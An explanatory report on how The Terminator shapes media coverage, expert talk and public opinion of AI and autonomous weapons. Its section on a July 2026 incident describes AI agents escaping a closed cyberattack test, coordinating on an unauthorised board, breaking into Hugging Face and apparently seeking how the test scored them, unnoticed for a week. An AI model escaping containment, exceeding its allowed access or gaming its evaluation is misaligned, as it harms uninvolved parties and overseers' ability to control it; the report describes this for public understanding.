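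There is also an incentive to alarm people. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, cites a 2020 study by Neri and Cozman which found that actual harms from AI did not set off viral posts on social media, while experts and influencers considerably influenced how the story developed there. If that still holds, a famous person's comparison of AI to a film may well spread further than news of a wrongful arrest.

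### The available pictures

In 2019, as *Terminator: Dark Fate* reached cinemas, BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported that news outlets had repeatedly used stills from the series to illustrate fairly minor advances in AI. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, said she skipped over such pictures as she would an advert, and wanted journalists to show the cubicles of AI developers instead. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said he assumed the articles were clickbait. The BBC illustrated its own article with the Terminator and ended by asking readers whether they would have clicked on it without the killer robot.

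Journalists often have few other images to choose from. An Oxford researcher told the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?* that most newsrooms presumably rely on stock libraries, which mainly offer blue brains and robots touching screens of code. She found journalists' use of these images understandable. Pictures from 10 or even 25 years ago look much like today's, although the technology has changed enormously. According to AI4Media, a European research network, an image search for "artificial intelligence" returns shiny humanoid robots, glowing brains or the Terminator.

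The robot's human shape probably came from cinema. *Position* cites a study of 134 highly rated science fiction films, which contained 108 robots with AI. Of these, 74 had a human form, and 68 of those were intelligent enough to interact with people at nearly a human level. People who learned about AI from these films would expect a machine with humanlike intelligence to look human as well.

Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists the Terminator, humanlike robots, glowing brains, and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand among the most common stock images of AI, along with an overuse of blue. Workshop participants noticed a shortage of pictures showing people or specific technologies such as image recognition. Better Images of AI, a non-profit collaboration, consulted more than 100 experts over a year, so the guide is good evidence of what specialists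 dislike, but it doesn't measure how often newspapers print these images.

The most persuasive objection to pictures of sentient robots is that they hide the accountability of the people who develop AI. Better Images of AI (2023) makes this argument and adds that the pictures suggest robots where none exist. *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (Chubb and Çetin, 2022) makes a similar complaint and also argues that such pictures, in which the robots are usually white, reinforce damaging stereotypes. A picture of an android above a report of Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, for example, would have drawn attention away from the police who relied on a bad match.

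Better pictures are available, but they also promote particular views of AI. AI4Media obtained 14 images about human labour, power and resource extraction from three commissioned artists and an open call. These suit an article about working conditions or mining, but they would be hardly better than the Terminator for one about losing control of AI, because a program pursuing the wrong objective looks like any other program.

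### What the experts complain about

Researchers who dislike the film have different reasons. Yoshua Bengio told the BBC in 2019 that the films did not fit the current understanding of how AI systems are built. He also said that superintelligent systems were very far off, and that the best AI of the day could not control the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said it was unrealistic to expect machines to act beyond their creators' control, because recent progress still involved very specific skills.

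Bengio has since become more worried about AI. He signed both open letters of 2023, and in 2024 he told the journalist Stephen Witt that he had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen, according to a column on Fox News. His complaint about how the films portray AI can still hold, since a pathogen is nothing like an army of metal soldiers. But anyone who quotes the 2019 interviews as evidence that experts reject the danger is relying on a reassuring forecast that Bengio has abandoned.

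The BBC's article used a killer robot to attract readers, but it also covered face recognition used against Uighurs in China, bots that manipulate elections, and deepfakes. The image therefore does not always crowd out other subjects. Bryson and Lawrence both thought the film might at least make people think about autonomous weapons. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers come away more or less worried about present harms.

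In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in fields ranging from computing to literature about the stories they thought dominated public discussion of AI (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). The academics mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other science fiction, followed by HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They described a public conversation split between AI as a threat and AI as the solution to everything, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies. One predicted that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" in any story and checking whether it still made sense.

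Several interviewees observed that these stories often leave out designers, programmers and operators, which makes the conflict look like people against machines. This fits the Terminator image, but it fits *Terminator 2* less well because the engineer Miles Dyson has a major part in it.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves. The interviewers also assumed that dominant stories exist by asking what they were. The interviews can therefore show that academics in 2020 thought the Terminator was everywhere, but checking whether they were right requires studying the newspapers themselves.

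### What the newspapers print

Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines about AI from British newspapers between January and May 2023 and sorted them by hand into themes. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", contained 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. A further 26 per cent explained AI or described new products, and 13 per cent were about useful applications. Only 11 per cent reported failures or misuse, such as a mayor's threat to sue after ChatGPT claimed he had been jailed for bribery.

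Much of that danger had nothing to do with AI takeover. Roe and Perkins give the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" as an example of the theme. The headline sounds like the film, but it reports a forecast about employment. The theme was more common in The Times, at 47 per cent of headlines, than in the tabloid Daily Mail, at 29 per cent, although the Mail's share rests on only about 30 headlines. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement about extinction, so they missed nearly all the coverage of it.

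Earlier studies differ on how alarming news coverage of AI is. Roe and Perkins summarise J. Scott Brennen's 2018 analysis of 760 British articles, in which Brennen argued that the news dwelt on sensational threats to the world instead of more urgent and realistic dangers. Brennen also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy, but Roe and Perkins did not find this division in their headlines. In the United States, Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of The New York Times. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, the newspaper's AI coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although Anthis and colleagues note that Fast and Horvitz also found growing concern about losing control of AI.

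Recent studies are much larger because researchers use language models to read the articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm or risk and to classify those harms and risks. An article could fall into several categories.

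| Harm or risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Effects on thought and feeling, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Abusive, sexual or dangerous content | 8.3% |
| Extinction, loss of control and misalignment | 7.2% |
| Damage to the environment | 1.9% |

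Articles about economic harm were about three and a half times as common as articles about existential risk, and privacy and discrimination each appeared nearly twice as often as existential risk. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of all 42,853 articles. Among articles on harm, the share about existential risk was 9.0 per cent in Europe and lowest in Africa.

These figures are rough. The team compared GPT-4o's labels for 1,060 summaries of harms with labels from two of the researchers. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones, was 0.60 out of 1, and about 15 per cent of its labels were plainly wrong. The team dropped the categories in which GPT-4o missed the most cases, but kept existential risk. Paywalls blocked most of the articles the team tried to collect, so the sample leans towards free news. Even so, the errors would have to be very large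 for extinction to be a leading subject of AI news.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers six countries and uses different categories. GPT-4o applied these much more reliably, with an F1 score of 0.90. Of the American articles that mentioned a harm, 37.3 per cent covered socioeconomic or environmental damage, 31.1 per cent malicious use, 20.2 per cent discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0 per cent failures or limitations of AI systems. The last category includes more than takeover stories. In left-leaning outlets it mostly meant unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about loss of control and the end of humankind.

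Right-leaning American outlets also wrote about discrimination more than left-leaning ones did (36.1 per cent against 24.9 per cent). They covered problems such as chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The same newspapers can evidently take an interest in both extinction and present harms, although readers of right-leaning and left-leaning outlets may hear about quite different harms. Outlets rated simply "right" supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so their figures are less reliable than the others.

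Much AI news isn't about harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found negative impacts in 19.1 per cent of 91,930 articles. That is about half the share in the 27-country sample, probably because the studies selected articles differently. In 2023, the business channel CNBC covered chatbots more than any other American television channel that Columbia Journalism Review compared.

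None of these studies counts references to *The Terminator*. The closest is by Anthis and colleagues, who used software to find clusters of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, mostly from 2018 to 2023. On Twitter, "terminator" was in a cluster with "movie", "film", "robocop" and "bumblebee" (a robot from the *Transformers* films), while a separate cluster about existential risk included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". People apparently often mentioned the film simply as a film. In the newspapers, one cluster combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", which suggests that journalists write about killer robots and the end of the world in similar terms. The clusters do not show how many articles contain these words.

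The counts are hard to reconcile with the experts' impression. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who took part in both 2025 studies, spoke in 2023 of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI, as quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. He was commenting on ChatGPT's first months, when, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, headlines included one about a "godfather of AI" who said it could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. Readers probably remember a headline like that longer than ten articles about privacy, so the Terminator image may shape how people remember AI news even though it appears in little of it. Or the image may mainly influence the tone and illustration of articles about other subjects, which a count of themes would miss.

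### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, journalists had a real incident to compare with the film. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

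METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test scored agents, and that stealing the answers seemed to matter less.

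This motive makes the incident similar to the case of the boat that circled for points. In both cases, people set a measurable goal for a system, and pursuing that goal led the system to behave in ways they hadn't intended. The boat stayed inside its game, but the agents had the skills to leave their test and harm a company that had nothing to do with it. METR's account of the motive doesn't involve hostility to people or a wish to survive.

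In July, before METR's investigation, an Associated Press article on WTOP reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, when news that a rogue system had hacked another company "on its own" alarmed people around the world. The article said the film now looked more like a forecast than pure speculation. It quoted Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, calling the break-in "the first true AI safety incident". Further down, it said the Skynet of the films was not imminent.

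The comparison is accurate in several important ways. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their developers had not anticipated that they would. The agents crossed a boundary that was supposed to contain them. Skynet could start a war because the military had given it control of the missiles, and similarly, OpenAI's agents could break into a company partly because OpenAI was testing them on that skill. The article also fits the films in blaming people who pursue money or power for pushing the technology forward.

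The name "Skynet" suggests a single, self-aware mind that has decided to exterminate humanity, but METR described hundreds of agents exchanging messages about a test. Two of the article's other comparisons fit better: the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door, and the alien queen in *Aliens* that learns to use a lift. These animals get past a barrier to reach what is on the other side, and audiences don't see that as an attempt to rule the world. The Skynet comparison also led the article from the break-in to Israel's software for suggesting military targets, though the two have little in common except that people compare both to the film.

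The most important omission is the scorer, which the Associated Press could hardly have reported in July. Without it, readers know that an AI did something alarming but not why, and they can fill that gap with the film's explanation. The comparison also hides how slowly people reacted. Skynet's operators panic almost at once, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. Someone thinking of Skynet will worry about a machine that fights back when people try to switch it off, but the more urgent problem in this case was that the people who could switch the agents off did not know they needed to.

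NPR's *Cineplexity*, a radio discussion about films, returned to the incident in September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies. Scott Detrow, one of the network's hosts, chose *The Terminator* and summed up its lesson as saying that if you give AI too much power, it takes control and comes to kill you. He added that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred HAL, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and *Ex Machina*, in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in to die. Both films interested him because the machines' creators meant well and got something they had not intended.

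Brumfiel's choice kept more of the story than the Skynet comparison, which leaves out the agents' task. He told listeners about the 1,200 agents and their strange messages, and explained that nobody had told them to break in but that "they were given a task, and this is how they went about it". HAL fits because it, too, was carrying out a task. One scientist whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed described HAL's killings as an error of specification, because the system put the mission's outcome above the crew's lives.

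*Ex Machina* may make the agents seem more mysterious than they were. Brumfiel valued its ending because viewers realise that they never knew what the robot was thinking. But investigators of the Hugging Face attack had tens of thousands of messages and files to work from, and METR tentatively concluded that the agents were probably trying to find out how they would be marked on the test. Brumfiel, who had read some of the messages, told listeners that the agents had a task but did not mention METR's conclusion.

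## Killer robots, autonomous weapons and the effect of film on opinion

The Terminator image comes closest to reality with weapons, where it resembles something armies are really doing. It also causes a lot of confusion there, because people use "killer robots" for weapons that choose their own targets, for software that suggests targets to soldiers, and for machines that turn on the people who built them, as Skynet does. The first two raise serious problems even when they do exactly what their owners want.

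### Obedient machines

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. It relies on its sensors and on target characteristics that people define in advance, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Whoever activates it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The weapon doesn't have to look like a soldier or use AI. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if the operator chooses the target and decides when to fire.

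Lavender and the Gospel, two systems that the Israeli army has used in Gaza, support the people who identify targets. Investigative journalists reported that the army used algorithmic tools to generate lists of people and select targets. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against automatically confusing these tools with weapons that decide on an attack and carry it out.

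A human decision is a weak safeguard if the human only approves what the software recommends. According to Prompt Media, the data may be old, incomplete or biased, fast operations leave less time to check it, and operators may get used to accepting the recommendations. Something similar went wrong when Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, but police can release someone they have arrested by mistake, while an air strike cannot be undone.

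An autonomous weapon can kill civilians without rebelling against its operators. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that attacks lorries of a certain shape on a certain road, and an hour later it destroys an aid convoy of similar lorries, killing civilians. The weapon has worked as designed. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether anyone broke the law depends largely on what the commander knew and should have foreseen at launch. The commander might blame the manufacturer for a weapon that can't recognise an aid convoy, and the manufacturer might reply that the army should never have used it on that road. According to Prompt Media, the United Nations' position is that the states and people involved remain responsible because they can't transfer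 responsibility to a machine. That position doesn't settle which person a court should hold responsible.

Solving alignment would not settle these questions either. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could reach armed groups and criminal organisations. A weapon controlled by such a group is more dangerous the more reliably it follows commands.

Autonomous weapons are still connected to machine takeover, because Christiano thinks misaligned systems might seek influence that includes control of the military. Anyone who fears losing control of AI therefore has another reason to keep people in charge of weapons. But the legal case for human control would hold even if takeover were impossible.

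Despite its name, General Selva's "Terminator conundrum" of 2016 was about weapons that operate as instructed. Ten years later, governments had still not agreed on rules for them.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

In September 2026 the prospects for an agreement on autonomous weapons looked fairly good. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September a group of government experts reached consensus on a report containing the elements of a possible new agreement, but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

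Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots (a coalition formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) wanted governments to turn that report into a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots wants the ban to cover weapons that target people and weapons that people can't meaningfully control.

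The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. Countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Before the meeting, Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The conference made decisions by consensus, so a single country could have blocked the proposal.

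Critics of the result included Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states had decided to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons "enable atrocities". His complaint was about what people do with the weapons, although his organisation is best known for warning about much more powerful AI.

It is hard to tell how much harm autonomous weapons already do. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn said they were no longer a hypothetical threat, citing growing reports of testing and deployment. The Los Angeles Times was more cautious, reporting that activists say drones have independently struck targets in some conflicts but that widespread use hasn't begun. A News pointed out that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in an attack. A strike by a fully autonomous drone can look the same from the ground as one by a remotely piloted drone.

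Campaigners have also borrowed language from the wider AI debate. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, though her organisation's stated concerns were mostly unlawful killing, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability, none of which threatens humanity with extinction.

### American policy

The United States is keeping open the option of giving machines more authority. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not announce the change. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document says that a human currently initiates each action. In future, AI may initiate actions while humans monitor it, and the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The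 document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the new doctrine. The change would still be large, because a strike that a person must initiate can't happen until they act, while a person who only monitors has to notice a mistake and intervene in time. OpenAI failed to do this when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

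In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The existing policy requires reviews of how commanders and operators will control such weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

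On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that will supply autonomous and robotic systems to all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Two weeks later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a rare look at how well such projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone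 would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects can't show how common these problems are among the department's more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten positions, which is likely to affect many more projects.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and in late February Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

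Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without people, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that largely favours the Pentagon. A model could make such errors without having any goal of its own.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California held one designation unlawful because the statute defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop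 it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges didn't question Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to what the company does, whatever its reasons.

Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth announced his conclusion before the required review was finished, and that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

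The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order when commanders needed it, which is nearly the opposite of the fear in the films, where Skynet attacks without orders. The usual definition of alignment doesn't fully cover this case, because the designers and the users intended different things, and engineers can't settle which of them Claude should obey.

### The name "killer robots"

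Supporters of autonomous weapons have long accused campaigners of exploiting films. Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes in 2013 that Human Rights Watch relied on scare tactics and that the killer robots meme was central to its campaign.

The accusation that films drive opposition to autonomous weapons has some legal importance. The Martens Clause of the Hague Convention encourages states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" when no specific rule covers a practice. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. If people oppose these weapons mainly because a film frightened them, their opposition is weaker evidence of the public conscience.

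In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether wording such as "killer robots" affects opinion of autonomous weapons. She described the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. Her survey asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read technical language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used "autonomous weapons" for half the sample and "killer robots" for the other half. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and most supported a campaign to ban them. The wording made almost no difference to either result.

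With 500 people in each group, a difference of up to about six percentage points could easily arise by chance. The survey could therefore have missed a small effect of the name, but probably not the large one that McNeal's accusation implies.

### Reminding people of films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then examined the films as well as the name. They published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* and summarised it on Good Authority, a political science website. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards.

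People who saw the film questions first had the films fresh in mind when they were asked about autonomous weapons. If a reminder of killer robots on screen is enough to turn people against these weapons, this group should have been more opposed. Young and Carpenter found no significant difference. They also found that calling the weapons "killer robots" had no effect.

These are good reasons to doubt that campaigners could raise opposition much by mentioning the Terminator, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves. Most Americans had already seen at least one film about AI. If the films shaped most people's idea of a military robot years ago, both halves of the sample came to the survey with that idea, and changing the order of the questions couldn't reveal its effect.

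People who reported seeing a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. However, Young and Carpenter could assign the order of the questions but not the amount of science fiction people had seen. People who distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines are dangerous, or an interest in technology may lead people both to watch science fiction and to think harder about how a weapon could fail. In either case, heavy viewers would be more opposed to the weapons even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Statistical controls can help only with differences that a survey measures, such as age.

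Among the heaviest viewers, those who answered the film questions first were more strongly opposed than those who answered them later. This comes closer to showing cause and effect than the rest of the result. Because the researchers controlled the order, the reminder may well have increased these viewers' opposition. But the heaviest viewers were a small part of the sample, so the difference could more easily have arisen by chance. Even if the effect is real, the result doesn't explain why the reminder affects fans and not other people. Fans may have more scenes to remember, or may take science fiction more seriously as a guide to the future.

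Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few cited science fiction as a reason to fear letting machines make decisions about killing. Most of the fears they described were philosophical, moral or tactical. Young and Carpenter conclude that people are more likely afraid of the weapons themselves than influenced by the campaign's language. This seems reasonable, although people don't always know where their fears come from. Someone who writes that a machine could "go out of control" may have got the idea from a newspaper, a faulty computer or *Terminator 2*.

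### What arguments do to opinion

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opinion can change when people hear reasons instead of labels. In his experiment, which Carpenter describes in another post on Duck of Minerva, 48 per cent of respondents given no added context opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives were somewhat less opposed. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, as it does with nuclear weapons, and that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

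Carpenter made three criticisms. She argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, so public opinion is best measured by what people say unprompted. She also objected that all the information Horowitz added favoured the weapons. He didn't ask anyone to imagine that they malfunctioned, killed civilians or made war more likely, although people in her own survey had raised such worries. Finally, she argued that he had measured when people will set aside their moral views for practical reasons, rather than the views themselves. Similarly, she said, some people will accept torture if told it will stop a ticking bomb, but that doesn't show that the public has no moral objection to it.

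The objection about one-sided information is the most damaging. Horowitz's experiment can show that favourable assumptions reduce opposition, but reading about malfunctions might increase it just as much. Sarah Kreps's study of drone polls gives a reason to expect this. According to Carpenter, it found that support for drone strikes falls when questions do not assume that the strikes are legal and effective, and falls further when the questions mention civilian casualties.

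Her complaint about leading questions is less convincing. Researchers give different people different information to find out which information matters, and they can't learn that from a neutral question. Governments will also describe these weapons as a way to protect soldiers, so it is useful to know how the public is likely to respond. Still, such experiments don't show what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them.

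Carpenter also argues that Horowitz's figures support her own view, since 50 per cent of people remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable scenarios. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent who opposed the weapons without reading any scenario, because it would mean the scenarios had not reduced opposition. The two figures may come from different questions or groups. The 48 per cent is more useful here, although it comes from a convenience sample and is lower than the majority in Carpenter's representative survey.

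If Horowitz and Carpenter are both broadly right, Americans respond more to claims about what a weapon will do than to its name. An official would probably win more support for autonomous weapons by talking about saving soldiers' lives than by complaining about the Terminator.

### Showing people a film

Unlike the people in these surveys, participants in *Meaning Through Fiction* watched a film. Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to one of two science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who claims to be building a time machine, and does not involve robots. Both groups then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered the same questions again about two weeks later.

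Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what care robots could do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale immediately after the film and almost a point higher two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use a care robot themselves or for their relatives. The difference was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 points later, and neither was statistically significant.

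With so few students, this doesn't rule out an effect. The margin of error on the first figure is about half a point either way, so the film could have raised willingness by up to two thirds of a point or reduced it by a third. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect connection. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted better with their values, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. However, only the choice of film was random, so the later steps are correlations that could partly reflect attitudes students already held. The researchers also suggest that understanding a technology better can put some people off it, which might explain why the film made so little difference overall.

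They acknowledge that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. *The Terminator* would be an obvious choice for testing that.

Written stories have had effects too. According to Appel and colleagues, Mara and Appel found in 2015 that people who had read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who had read a leaflet about it. In a 2014 study, Rapp and colleagues put facts into stories and later asked readers questions about the real world. Readers used information from both kinds of story, but less from fantastic stories than from those set in ordinary places. People may therefore treat some of what they see in science fiction as belonging only to the story.

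### Decades of exposure

*The Terminator* would most plausibly influence opinion through repeated exposure over many years, which is also the hardest effect to test. Someone who was ten in 1991 may have seen the second film several times, played the games, heard the jokes and read dozens of news articles illustrated with the same metal skull. An experiment lasting two hours, or even two weeks, can't reproduce that, and researchers can't find many otherwise similar Americans of the same age who have never come across the image. They could follow children over many years and record what they watch before they form opinions about AI, which would at least show whether the films came first. It wouldn't fully separate the films' influence from the children's existing attitudes, because wary children might choose different films.

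None of these experiments showed people a film about a hostile machine and then asked about autonomous weapons or losing control of AI. The weapons surveys also measured opposition, but a film might instead affect which danger comes to mind first. Two people may oppose autonomous weapons equally, one because she pictures a bombed aid convoy and the other because he pictures robots hunting the survivors of a nuclear war. They would probably want different rules, but they would give the same answer when asked whether they support or oppose the weapons. News headlines are easier to test than a lifetime of films, and Hoes and Gilardi have used them to study whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms.

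The films may also matter more to the people who run campaigns than to the public. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Scholars had often claimed that popular culture affects world politics, but had seldom tested the claim by observing the people involved. Such research can show how campaigners use a film, but not how the campaign would have fared without one.

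The campaigners used films. In 2014 Mary Wareham published a piece on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter wrote in 2013 that her conversations with campaigners suggested they had chosen the name "killer robots" mainly to attract the media, and that it seemed to have worked. Reporters were still using it in November 2026, when the Los Angeles Times put "AI killer robots" in its headline about the talks in Geneva.

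## The Terminator comparison as dismissal and as warning

Campaigners against autonomous weapons found that film references got them into the news. People who warn about losing control of AI have had more mixed results, because comparing the danger to *The Terminator* can mean either that it is made up or that the film gave fair warning of it. Resemblance to the film is poor evidence for either conclusion.

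### The film as a reason not to worry

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the rush to develop AI was "gambling with our lives". A remaining employee put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The columnist Rich Lowry replied to them in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). He began with Skynet and ended by denying that "we are living in the plot of *The Terminator*".

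Most of Lowry's arguments don't depend on the film. He doubts that software could kill everyone without some physical means of doing it, expects that people could unplug or contain a rogue system, and thinks nobody could trust China to keep an agreement to slow research. His containment argument looks weaker than it once did, because two months earlier OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly closed test and broken into a company, though that is far from killing everyone.

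Only one of Lowry's arguments depends on the film. He says that people who have seen how it ends are unlikely to give AI control of nuclear weapons. That may well be true, but it would mean people are safer because they took the film as a warning, which is an odd reason to ignore the warning. Just after suggesting that people could unplug a hostile AI, Lowry mentions that Skynet turned on people after they tried to deactivate it. He also uses the image as a threat himself when he discusses China, writing that if America stopped its research, "we'd still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics".

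Dismissing fears about AI because they resemble a film is an old argument. In 2019 the BBC compared *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which had influenced people's opinions of sharks in ways that didn't match the science. In the same article, which Slow Boring quotes, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook dismissed the fear of uncontrollable AI, saying "that's not going to happen". Zador and LeCun named the film in the title of an article that year, but they based their case on evolution.

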